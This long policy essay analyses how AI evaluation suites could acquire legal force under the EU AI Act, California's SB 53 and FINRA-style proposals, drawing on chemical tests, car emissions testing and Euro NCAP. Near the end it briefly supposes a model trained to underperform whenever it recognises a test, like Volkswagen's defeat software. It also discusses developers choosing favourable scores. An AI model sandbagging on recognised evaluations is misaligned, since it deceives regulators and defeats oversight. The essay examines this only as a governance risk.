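Suppose again that a decision body removes 20 laboratory tasks and one model's score rises from 58% to 62.5%. If the law names the old edition of the suite, the duty still does not apply to the developer. If the law refers to the current version, the duty applies at once. If a regulator adopts lists, the duty applies when the regulator adopts the new one. The other two links usually concern how a company shows that it tested its model properly, so a company could keep using the old tasks as long as it could justify them.

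### How the EU decides which models are riskiest

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission can judge with benchmarks and other tools. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a test that measures the amount of computation used in training rather than what the model can do.

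Under Article 51(3), the Commission must update the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" when necessary. It would do this through a *delegated act*, a binding rule that the Commission makes with powers lent by the EU's legislators. The European Parliament or the Council of national ministers has three months to block such an act and can extend that period by another three under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July.

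Article 51 contains no list of benchmarks for the Commission to supplement, and the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted one. The July amendments didn't change the article. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a review of the computing threshold stayed on the Commission's list for the year in an internal note from February, but the criteria for systemic risk got a lower priority. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission hadn't committed to changing the computing threshold, although tens of models were about to pass it.

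The Commission can also designate a single model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the seven criteria, which include the number of users as well as benchmarks and capability evaluations. A few faulty tasks are therefore unlikely to settle a designation. The drawback is that nobody can calculate the result beforehand, because the Commission can give a benchmark any weight it likes. A designated developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

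The new scientific panel has 60 independent experts who serve two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) lists model classification and evaluation methods among the panel's subjects. The panel could recommend a suite, but the Commission would make the decision.

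### A proposal for six benchmarks

The panel would have something to start from. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a method for the Commission's research centre, though it doesn't represent the Commission's position. It works like this:

1. A group of experts from several disciplines helps to choose a varied set of benchmarks. The proposal suggests six, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and machine-learning work.
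2. The regulator collects many models' scores and applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. This supplies the weights.
3. The regulator picks a reference model. Any model whose weighted score reaches the reference model's score has high-impact capabilities. The proposal uses GPT-4o as an illustration.
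4. A model that does badly on individual benchmarks doesn't have to take the rest.
5. The regulator updates the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months.

The weights in step 2 depend on how scores vary together, which has little to do with how dangerous a skill is. A regulator most concerned about laboratory planning would have to override those weights.

The suggested list has aged quickly. It includes part of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned in February 2026, and HumanEval, which San Joaquin and colleagues use as an example of saturation. Hobbhahn and colleagues expected this, so they want updates every six months. But a delegated act normally takes effect only after Parliament and the Council have had three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. A list that lasts six months could spend half or all of that time waiting to take effect.

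The proposal's criteria for choosing benchmarks would also give developers some indirect influence, because one sign that a benchmark is generally accepted is that companies use it to compare their own leading models. The proposal warns that such signs are open to cherry-picking. Baack and colleagues' data support this warning, since 63% of the benchmarks they found appeared in only one developer's announcements.

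The reference model is a clever idea because it moves the threshold whenever the tasks change. Suppose the reference model solves 72% of coding tasks and 42% of laboratory tasks, so it scores 60% on the original suite of 60 coding and 40 laboratory tasks. After the decision body removes 20 laboratory tasks, it scores 64.5%. The model from the earlier example rises from 58% to 62.5%, which is still below the threshold.

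This works only if the two models have similar strengths. If the reference model solves 50% of coding tasks and 75% of laboratory tasks, it also scores 60% at first, but its score drops to 56.25% when laboratory tasks are removed. The other model then crosses the threshold by a wide margin. A reference model also has to stay available for years, and its owner may prefer to shut it down.

### What the AI Act requires of the tests themselves

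*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article doesn't specify a suite of tasks, so the developer makes the first choice.

Developers can use the general-purpose AI code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter define their own levels of risk, choose evaluations and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The July 2026 amendments make clear that codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. A *harmonised standard*, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, would give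 that presumption for the duties it covered. A task list would therefore have much more legal weight in such a standard than in the code.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model for evaluation, order changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism of the pace and funding of enforcement. A small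 team will have trouble judging whether every developer's choice of tests is state of the art, so the developers' choices may go unchallenged.

The European Commission can also run its own evaluations, and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's employees have, including the model's weights. It can make the developer switch off logs that would record the testing, which would help keep held-out tasks secret. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can raise concerns about their independence.

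The regulation's chapter on evaluations covers access and experts but doesn't name any tests, so the Commission can choose them case by case. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the file, though not the Commission's internal documents. These rights are better than anything the US government offers developers under its classified benchmarking, but three weeks isn't long to check several hundred tasks for faulty tests.

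The EU AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15(2) asks the Commission to "encourage" benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, in cooperation with measurement and benchmarking authorities. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, analysed the article partly to inform those benchmarks. Encouraging a benchmark does not give its tasks legal force. Developers will have to declare their systems' accuracy and the measures they used, but only from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

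### How California makes companies keep their own promises

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the framework must explain how the company defines and assesses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. It must also describe how the company takes account of national and international standards and best practices the industry agrees on (bill digest, published by CalMatters), but the company doesn't have to adopt any of them.

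The idea behind the law, as Ziosi (2026) describes it in *Trust but Verify*, is that companies hold much of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose their evidence, while the government checks their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

A suite can still gain legal force in California through a company's promise. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation from a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework. If a developer promises in its framework to add stronger protections for any model that scores 60% on a named suite, it has to do so, and whoever maintains the suite can affect when the promise applies. The developer can change its framework, but must publish and justify any important change within 30 days.

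This gives companies a reason to be vague. If a company promises to act when a model scores 60% on version 3 of a public suite, everyone can see if it breaks that promise, but it is unlikely to be caught breaking a promise to consider "a range of relevant evaluations". SB 53 has made companies publish more, but it probably won't produce a shared threshold.

### What governments ask of private rule-makers

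Governments often rely on standards that private bodies write, and they have rules about which bodies deserve that trust. The widest-reaching ones come from the World Trade Organization. Its agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their product rules on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. In 2000 the committee that oversees the agreement adopted six principles for writing such standards:

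| Principle | What it would mean for an evaluation suite |
|---|---|
| Transparency | The maintainer announces changes early enough for comments to make a difference |
| Openness | Bodies from every WTO member can join on equal terms |
| Impartiality and consensus | The tasks don't favour one country's companies, and the body tries to reconcile all sides |
| Effectiveness and relevance | The suite measures what regulators need now, and stale tasks go |
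| Coherence | The body avoids duplicating another international suite |
| Development | Poorer countries get real help to take part |

A standard may not count as international if the body that sets it restricts membership. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body found that the group behind one set of rules wasn't an international standards body, because new countries could join only by invitation. An evaluation suite run by a small, closed group of governments could be rejected for the same reason. But the WTO agreement applied in that case might not apply to AI evaluations, because it covers products and many people use AI models as an online service.

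In the United States, a 1995 law requires federal agencies to use standards from *voluntary consensus bodies* unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Circular A-119, from the White House budget office, defines these bodies by their openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals process and consensus. An agency that uses its own standard instead must explain why. The circular also lets agencies use standards from other private groups. A consortium in which only paying members vote might not qualify as a consensus body, but an agency could still use its task suite if it gave good reasons.

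EU Regulation 1025/2012 keeps the government more closely involved. The Commission asks a European standards body for a standard, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. The standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the reference is published. If a member state or the European Parliament objects, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference. A 2022 amendment gave the final say on requested standards to national standards bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area, which is why CEN and CENELEC count those votes separately.

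These three sets of rules were all written for documents that change slowly. If a harmonised standard contained the tasks, the Commission would have to check and publish a new version each time somebody fixed a test. It would be much easier to put only the method in the standard and delegate the task list to a smaller group.

### Three court rulings

The first case began when cracks appeared in a Dublin youth centre that James Elliott Construction had built with crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the two companies argued over whether the stone met a European standard. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it, and that the court can therefore interpret it. The court relied on the Commission's control over the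 process, from requesting the standard to publishing its reference.

If a task list became part of a harmonised standard, a court could have to interpret a single task. If a model failed a task because it didn't use a function name the task never stated, as happened on SWE-bench Verified, its developer could ask a judge whether the standard required that name. The ruling is also a reason to keep the Commission's role from becoming a formality, because the court relied partly on that role in giving a private text legal effect.

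In the second case, two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of standards bodies, which sell their documents. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice held that the public interest in disclosure outweighed these commercial interests, because people need to be able to read the rules that the law expects them to follow.

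This creates a problem for held-out tasks. The EU's rules on access to documents let the Commission refuse disclosure that would harm public security, and no public interest can override that refusal. This exception would probably cover a task about making a virus more infectious, but probably not a secret programming puzzle. For the puzzle, the Commission would have to rely on grounds that a public interest can override, such as protecting commercial interests or an inspection. A maintainer who hides tasks only to prevent contamination may therefore have a weaker legal case than one who hides dangerous tasks, at least if the tasks form part of a harmonised standard.

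The third case comes from the United States, where the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can have. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a *self-regulatory organisation*, a body that an industry funds and partly runs to set and enforce rules for its own members. It oversees stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA tried to expel a broker, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure that would take effect before the SEC reviewed the expulsion. Since a broker generally can't do business without belonging to FINRA, Alpine might have closed before that review.

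In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA, a private body, from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court held that Alpine was likely to win its argument that a private body can't make such a decision without government review. The ruling was preliminary and covered only expulsion, and the court let FINRA's proceedings continue. Seven months later, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a federal telephone subsidy because the FCC kept the final say.

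For an AI suite, the timing of the review would matter most. If a private maintainer's score would stop a developer from releasing its main product, a government agency should review the decision before it takes effect, because a review six months later may come too late. If the score only makes the developer pay for more testing, the developer can challenge it later and perhaps get its money back.

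### Where a task list gets its legitimacy

People might accept somebody else's task list because those who chose it know the subject, the procedure was fair, everyone affected was represented, or elected politicians can overrule the result. The AI Act uses a little of each. The scientific panel provides expertise, and a developer's right to reply makes the procedure somewhat fairer. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for the AI Office to consult scientists, industry and civil society about thresholds, and Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act.

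These sources of legitimacy often conflict. The most knowledgeable virologists may work for AI developers, so a committee with the most expertise would represent the public badly. Giving consumer groups half the votes would fix that, but most of their delegates couldn't tell whether an answer about viral proteins was right. Fair procedure takes time, and a broken task keeps distorting scores until the procedure ends.

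Accountability to elected politicians has its own problems. The European Parliament has 720 members, and few of them could judge an individual task. They can block a whole delegated act, but that power doesn't let them rewrite a line of it. Politicians may also care too much about which companies cross the threshold. A minister who hears that a popular national company will soon face an expensive legal duty could press for tasks that the company's model fails. On the other hand, 60 experts on two-year terms have no special right to decide how much risk from biological weapons 450 million people should accept.

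Experts can settle whether an answer key is right, but how much danger justifies a duty is a political question, and so, mostly, is the balance between laboratory work and coding. The technical and political questions can overlap. In the running example, dropping 20 laboratory tasks for the technical reason that the leading models have mastered them also makes a weaker model, which had solved only eight of them, subject to a legal duty.

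### Laws that refer to the "current version"

A law can refer to a private document in two ways. A *static reference* names one edition, such as version 3 of a test suite. A *dynamic reference* means whichever edition is current, so the private body that publishes the document can change people's legal duties by publishing a new edition.

Pennsylvania's law on injured workers used a dynamic reference, requiring doctors to rate each worker's impairment under the "most recent edition" of an American Medical Association guide. A worker rated below 50% could be reclassified from totally to partially disabled, and benefits for partial disability stopped after 500 weeks. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the state's highest court struck this down because the legislature had given a private association power over the standard without guiding how the association should use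 it or requiring hearings, public comments or reasons.

The legislature replaced the law in 2018. The new law specified the sixth edition of the guide, including which printing, and lowered the threshold from 50% to 35%. A new way of measuring can need a new threshold, and here an elected body had to choose it. A new version of an AI suite creates a very similar problem.

US federal rules also avoid dynamic references. When an agency incorporates a private document into a regulation, later revisions have no effect until the agency approves them. The document must also be reasonably available to the people it affects, which would be hard to arrange for secret tasks. In the EU, a new version of a harmonised standard likewise gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes a reference to it.

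Static references are safer, but they suit AI badly. Once the tasks leak and models learn them, the law still requires a test that no longer measures much. At the rate Baack and colleagues recorded, 11 developers would release about 35 models in the shortest period Parliament and the Council normally have to object to a delegated act.

The "state of the art" link avoids this delay, but it is also a kind of dynamic reference. When OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified was too flawed to use, it became harder for any developer to defend relying on that suite under Article 55. The announcement slightly changed what the law required of OpenAI's competitors, without needing a regulator's approval. This change was a good one, but a company could also try to discredit a sound test that made its models look dangerous, and a regulator with 36 evaluators might take a while to notice.

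Financial regulation offers a faster kind of government control. FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC. Most need approval, but some routine ones take effect on filing, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. A law on AI evaluations could likewise let repairs to a faulty test take effect on filing, subject to later suspension, and require advance approval for any change that moves a model's score by more than two points, the limit suggested earlier for a full committee vote.

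## What tests with legal force in other fields show

Governments have relied on shared tests of chemicals and cars for decades, and some of those tests have become outdated. The EU left one car emissions test unchanged for twenty years, though officials knew for more than half that time that its results were misleading. Chemical safety tests also have legal force, but governments have managed to replace old ones. Euro NCAP's crash ratings, which have no legal force, get tougher on a schedule that car makers know years ahead.

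### How a chemical test enters and leaves

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, has published Test Guidelines for chemicals since 1981. Each guideline describes how a laboratory should measure one property, such as whether a substance poisons rats. Under a rule called *mutual acceptance of data*, governments must accept safety data from another member country if the laboratory followed the guideline and the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice. A company can therefore test a chemical once instead of once per country.

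The procedure in OECD (2009) has five main steps:

1. A government, company, scientific society or campaign group suggests a test. An official called a national co-ordinator usually submits it, on a form that covers the regulatory need, the science, animal welfare, cost and evidence that the method works.
2. The national co-ordinators, who meet at least once a year, accept the project, ask for more information or refuse it. They must give reasons unless they accept.
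3. Where feasible, several laboratories try the method to see whether they get the same results. This is a *ring test*.
4. Countries usually get six to 12 weeks to comment on a draft. If a country doesn't reply or ask for more time, the OECD assumes that it agrees.
5. The co-ordinators approve the text by consensus. It then goes to a joint meeting of senior chemicals officials, an environment committee and finally the OECD's Council.

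AI evaluation could easily copy the ring test by having three outside evaluators run each proposed task on the same model before the task counts. *Evaluation Cards* found that organisations reporting on the same measure often disagreed, so this check would catch real problems. But evaluators can all agree on a wrong score, as they would have on the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified.

Mutual acceptance also risks letting developers choose the most favorable of several results. Suppose five approved evaluators can test a model whose true score is 61%, and each result has an independent standard error of 2 points. Each evaluator has a 31% chance of reporting a score below a 60% threshold. A developer that could try all five and submit only the lowest score would avoid the legal duty 84% of the time. A regulator could prevent this by making evaluators register every test before they start it.

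### Replacing one toxicity test

Guideline 401 measured how poisonous a chemical is when an animal swallows a single dose. It was among the first guidelines that the OECD adopted in 1981. A revision in 1987 cut the number of animals from 30 to 20 per test, but critics still wanted it gone. Three gentler methods, Guidelines 420, 423 and 425, already existed by the late 1990s, but they didn't yet cover everything that regulators needed to know. OECD's *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines and the Deletion of One* (2001) gives the dates of their revision:

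| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 1999 | The joint meeting agrees in principle to delete 401 after a thorough revision of the other three |
| February 2000 | It extends the timetable because of unexpected problems, such as how to test mixtures |
| August 2000 | Experts reach full agreement on the new texts |
| March 2001 | National co-ordinators approve them |
| June 2001 | The joint meeting endorses them |
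| October 2001 | The environment committee agrees |
| December 2001 | The Council adopts them |
| December 2002 | The OECD deletes 401 |

The revision took two and a half years, and deleting the old test took one more. Nine months of that came after the national co-ordinators had approved the texts. Some of that time was useful, because a US review of the statistics in Guideline 425 led to some late technical corrections. A completely new test would take longer, since somebody has to develop and validate it first. In an appeal published by the OECD, the co-ordinators have called for urgent funding to check whether methods from single laboratories work elsewhere, so validation is probably a bottleneck.

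Anyone who proposes deleting a guideline has to show that regulators don't need it and won't need it in the foreseeable future. A similar rule would have protected the 20 laboratory tasks that leading AI models had mastered but that a regulator still used to check weaker ones. But such a rule can also keep a bad test in use, such as Guideline 401, which lasted 21 years.

The OECD also decided in advance what would happen to old results. Governments would keep accepting studies that began before the deletion date, even if a company submitted them years later, but they could refuse any that began afterwards. The OECD's *Section 4 health effects replaced and cancelled test guidelines* notes that since 2012 laboratories and regulators have had 18 months to adjust after a decision, which is much too long for AI.

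### The emissions test that Europe kept too long

The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) was a laboratory test in which a car ran on rollers at 20 to 30 °C, repeating a slow urban pattern four times before a faster stretch. The EU, which last updated the test in 1997, used the results to enforce limits on pollutants and, after a 2009 law, targets for the average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The test was poorly suited to enforcing the CO₂ targets. *From Laboratory to Road* (2014), by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, points out that it was not designed to measure average fuel use or CO₂ emissions.

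European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) reproduces the ICCT's figures for new cars, in grams of CO₂ per kilometre:

| Year | Official test | Estimate for the road | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2016 | 118 | 165 | 40% |

Official emissions fell by 52 grams but emissions on the road fell by only 17, so about two-thirds of the improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The gap between official and road emissions grew by 11 percentage points in the eight years before 2009 and by 22 in the seven years after. This fits the idea that manufacturers tuned their cars more closely to the test once it had more legal weight, though taxes based on the official figures gave them another reason to do so.

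The road estimates come from drivers who record their fuel use on a German website. They may drive faster than most Europeans, but that would explain a constant gap better than a growing one.

Diesel cars had a similar problem with nitrogen oxides, which damage people's health. When the Commission's research centre tested diesel cars on the road, they emitted two to four times the legal limit on average, and up to 14 times the limit in some parts of a trip.

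In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. The company admitted that 11 million of its diesel cars worldwide contained software that recognised a laboratory test and turned the emissions controls on for it. Europe's laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), couldn't detect this because the controls were on whenever anyone ran it.

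Manufacturers other than Volkswagen had also tuned their emissions controls to work best under test conditions. The European Parliament investigated, and its *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017) describes an email from April 2012 in which the European Commission's researchers reported a diesel car that met the limits only between 20 and 30 °C. An official in the industry department replied that it was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating". No European authority looked for illegal software before September 2015, although US regulators had found it in cars and lorries in the 1990s.

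### Who could have changed the test

A 2007 law required the Commission to review the test and adapt it if it no longer reflected real driving. The Commission could draft a change, but a committee of national governments had to approve it by a qualified majority, and the European Parliament or the Council of national ministers could still block it. If the committee refused or couldn't decide, the Commission could take the matter directly to the ministers, but it never did.

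Officials knew about the gap in nitrogen oxide emissions by 2004 or 2005. In November 2010 the Commission's researchers concluded that portable equipment could measure emissions on the road well enough for a legal test. Participants at a workshop that month expected the new test to be ready by the end of 2012. A working group then took until February 2013 to choose the portable equipment, which lawmakers had already suggested considering in the 2007 law. In March 2015 six countries denied the proposal a majority, which delayed the first vote by two months. The road test became compulsory for new models in September 2017.

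Part of the delay had good technical reasons. Engineers first built the portable equipment for heavy vehicles, and a drive through traffic is hard to repeat exactly. Governments also wanted to spare the car industry after the 2008 financial crisis. But Gieseke and Gerbrandy conclude that these problems and the normal pace of EU decisions don't fully explain the delay. They also blame lobbying and a lack of political will.

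The working group accepted everyone who applied, but most of those who came worked for the car industry. At three meetings in 2016, each with 43 to 47 people, car makers sent 21 to 23, other automotive companies sent nine to 12, and national governments sent five to seven. Research institutes and civil society together sent one or two. Those meetings came after the main delays, but the inquiry found that industry experts were in the majority more generally and kept reopening settled questions. The steel companies had to pay people to attend the National Fire Protection Association's meeting, while the car industry only had to keep attending meetings that most governments skipped.

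Gieseke and Gerbrandy were politicians investigating other politicians and officials, so their judgments about who was to blame deserve some caution. Their account of who attended meetings and who blocked votes is more reliable, because they could check it against the minutes.

The Volkswagen scandal sped up work on emissions limits for the road test. Officials had started that work in February 2015, and the committee approved the limits on 28 October, only weeks after the news broke. But governments also weakened the legal limit of 80 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre by initially allowing 2.1 times as much, or 168 mg, in the road test. Measurement error of up to 30% would have justified only 104 mg. Manufacturers needed some time to fit better equipment, but many cars already in production could have met a limit of about 120 mg.

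An AI regulator would face similar bargaining each time it replaced a test suite. Developers near the threshold could ask for a margin to cover the uncertainty in the new scores, and then for a slightly larger one. They would have a harder time getting a margin if the regulator had fixed the method for converting the threshold to the new suite before anyone tested a model on it.

### Whether the new tests closed the gap

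In 2017 the EU also began to replace the NEDC with a more realistic laboratory test, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) recalculated the CO₂ gap from drivers' fuel records and found it was about 37% for cars from 2016. Based on the same kind of records, the gap was 11 to 12% for cars from 2021 to 2023, excluding plug-in hybrids.

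New cars have also had to carry fuel monitors since 2021, and data from these monitors suggest a larger gap of 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023. The one-point rise could easily be noise, since the 2023 data cover only about 13% of that year's cars of this type, but the fuel records also show a gradual rise.

Plug-in hybrids are much worse. In 2023 they emitted about five times as much CO₂ on the road as the official figure, mainly because the test overestimates how much people drive on electricity. The argument has moved from the driving cycle to the formula behind that estimate. According to newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026), the EU corrected the formula in 2025 and plans another correction in 2027, but a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections.

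The fuel monitors may matter more than the new test. The Commission has until the end of 2026 to assess whether it could use their data to adjust each manufacturer's results from 2030, so that a growing gap would no longer help a company meet its target.

### Euro NCAP's scheduled changes

Euro NCAP, which is backed by 16 public and private organisations, crash-tests new cars and rates them from zero to five stars. It published its first results in 1997. Few manufacturers would want to advertise a rating of one star or none, but they can legally sell the car.

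Euro NCAP announces its plans early. In November 2022 it published a roadmap that led to new tests in 2026 (Euro NCAP, 2022), and *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* gives 2029 and 2032 as the dates for the next two rounds. *Euro NCAP and the New Era of Vehicle Safety Assessment*, by the programme's secretary general (van Ratingen, 2025), reports that work on the 2029 tests has already begun. Ratings expire after six years. Three-quarters of the cars rated in the last six years got five stars, so without tougher tests the stars would soon give buyers very little information, a problem AI researchers would call saturation.

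Euro NCAP's 2026 revision is its largest since 2009. Euro NCAP (2025) describes four separate scores: safe driving, avoiding a crash, protecting people in a crash, and helping rescuers afterwards. A car must reach a minimum in each to earn a given number of stars, so good driver assistance can't make up for a weak body structure.

An AI law could similarly set a separate threshold for laboratory planning. The model in the running example solves 40% of laboratory tasks, and adding or removing coding tasks from the suite would not change that figure.

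Euro NCAP has also made its tests harder to tune for. Manufacturers predict how their automatic brakes will perform in many situations, and Euro NCAP checks the predictions. It also tests less standard situations, such as bad weather or a collision with only a small part of another car, and drives 2,000 km on public roads to see whether cars read speed limits correctly. Similarly, an AI developer could submit predicted results for a large set of tasks, and an evaluator could check a random sample that the developer hasn't seen. But this would work only if the developer were penalized for wrong predictions.

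### Whether freedom from law explains the difference

Euro NCAP probably benefits from its tests having no legal force. If Euro NCAP designs a bad test, a car may lose a star, but nobody has to take the car off the market. No committee of governments has to approve each change to the tests. The programme can also go further than the law. EU rules have required speed assistance in new models since 2022, and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, welcomes Euro NCAP's new road checks of whether the assistance works (*Euro NCAP*, 2026).

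But Euro NCAP isn't especially fast. Work on the roadmap started in early 2020, and the pandemic delayed it by more than a year, so the 2026 tests took about six years. The OECD revised its three toxicity tests in less than half that time, although its rules are binding. It also announced 56 guideline updates in June 2025 (Slankster-Schmierer, 2025, *OECD Releases 2025 Test Guideline Programme Updates*). Euro NCAP's advantage over the NEDC is that its tests change on a regular schedule that everyone knows, so a manufacturer that dislikes the next change can't simply hope that the old test will stay in place.

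The NEDC had no such date. The 2007 law required a review but set no deadline for a new test, and several governments that could delay it had reasons to protect their car makers. Chemical companies had less reason to defend Guideline 401, since the alternatives used fewer animals and one set of results would still satisfy every member country. Three cases are too few to separate these causes properly. But EU governments approved the road limits within weeks of the scandal through the same legal procedure, so that can't have been the main obstacle.

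### What carries over to AI

Publishing a toxicity test doesn't change the chemical. Publishing the NEDC was riskier because engineers could tune a car to it, though they had to do so deliberately. An AI model can learn published tasks without anyone intending it. The OECD's practice of publishing its tests is therefore a poor fit for AI, but much of the rest of its procedure would work well.

Euro NCAP's long notice works because the easiest way to pass a crash test is usually to build a safer car. An AI maintainer could announce which skills it will test in two years, but it would have to keep the tasks themselves secret. Even announcing the skills could backfire if they are dangerous. A developer might respond by removing the skill from its model, which would be good, or by training the model to do badly whenever it recognises a test, much as Volkswagen's software cut emissions only when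 it detected a test.

The intervals between revisions don't suit AI evaluations either. Three years is reasonable for car tests, but a suite can become too easy for AI models in less than one. AI results can also go out of date sooner. A sound rat study from 1990 still describes the same chemical, while an AI model that scored 58% last year may do better today with improved software tools, even without retraining.

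The check against real-world results is the hardest part to copy. Regulators could see that the NEDC had failed because millions of people buy fuel. Companies can check coding tests in a similar way, by counting how often a model's work is usable. But checking a test of biological weapons skills this way would mean waiting for real attacks. A separate team could instead write new tasks of the same kind and compare the scores, but it would need roughly 800 tasks in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as 7 percentage points.

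Emissions regulators also knew to look for readings that were too low, because every manufacturer wanted low ones. AI developers sometimes want high scores and sometimes low ones, so the team would have to investigate gaps in both directions.

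## The competing designs compared

By December 2026, companies, officials and researchers had proposed or built five kinds of body that could run shared AI evaluations: an industry self-regulatory organisation, a government testing agency, a formal standards committee, an engineering consortium and a network of national AI institutes. Most of the recent proposals concern *frontier models*, the most advanced AI models, and leave open who would pick the individual tasks. The United States also has no federal law for them to work under. In early December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *AI leaders beg* that nearly three months of public appeals by AI companies had produced no new laws.

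### FINRA, which several plans copy

Brokerage firms fund FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees them, through fees. Public governors must outnumber industry governors on its board. Firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms so that the largest firms can't take every seat.

As Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) explains, FINRA isn't technically part of the government but gets its authority from the SEC, which essentially delegates the oversight of brokers to it. The industry funds FINRA, but the SEC has the final say. It has to approve most of FINRA's rule changes, and it can amend the rules itself, hear appeals against FINRA's penalties and remove governors who abuse their position.

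A public majority on the board can be lost if public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest, a worry that Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe as "composition drift" in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. On a board with seven public and six industry members, a single public member who starts consulting for a developer would give people with industry ties a majority.

The supervisor also has to understand the subject. The SEC knows a great deal about brokers but presumably very little about virology. If an AI body under the SEC dropped 20 laboratory tasks, the SEC could check that the body had followed its procedure, but it would need to hire scientists to judge whether anyone still needed the tasks.

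Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* also cites the body that sets reliability standards for the North American power grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which supervises that body, can approve a standard or send it back but can't rewrite it. The same limit would be a good one for officials reviewing individual AI evaluation tasks, because an official who can write tasks can also use them to target a particular company.

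### Google's plan and Hassabis's plan

Google's plan, published in June, proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO) that would set safety standards and, according to Walker (2026) in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, verify independent, voluntary audits. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* reports that the industry would fund FARO, a federal agency would supervise it, and independent and industry representatives would govern it together.

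Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the positions of five large developers in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*. Under Google's plan, they report, a developer would certify itself to FARO before releasing a significantly more capable model. Established audit firms would check each developer once a year, at first mainly to see whether it had followed its own stated process. Developers would therefore probably keep choosing their own tasks. An auditor who checks only the process could pass a developer that had followed it but used many faulty tests.

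Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body in July. It would test models itself, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that it could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Claims Journal describes a board of independent technical experts under federal oversight. Developers would submit each new model up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

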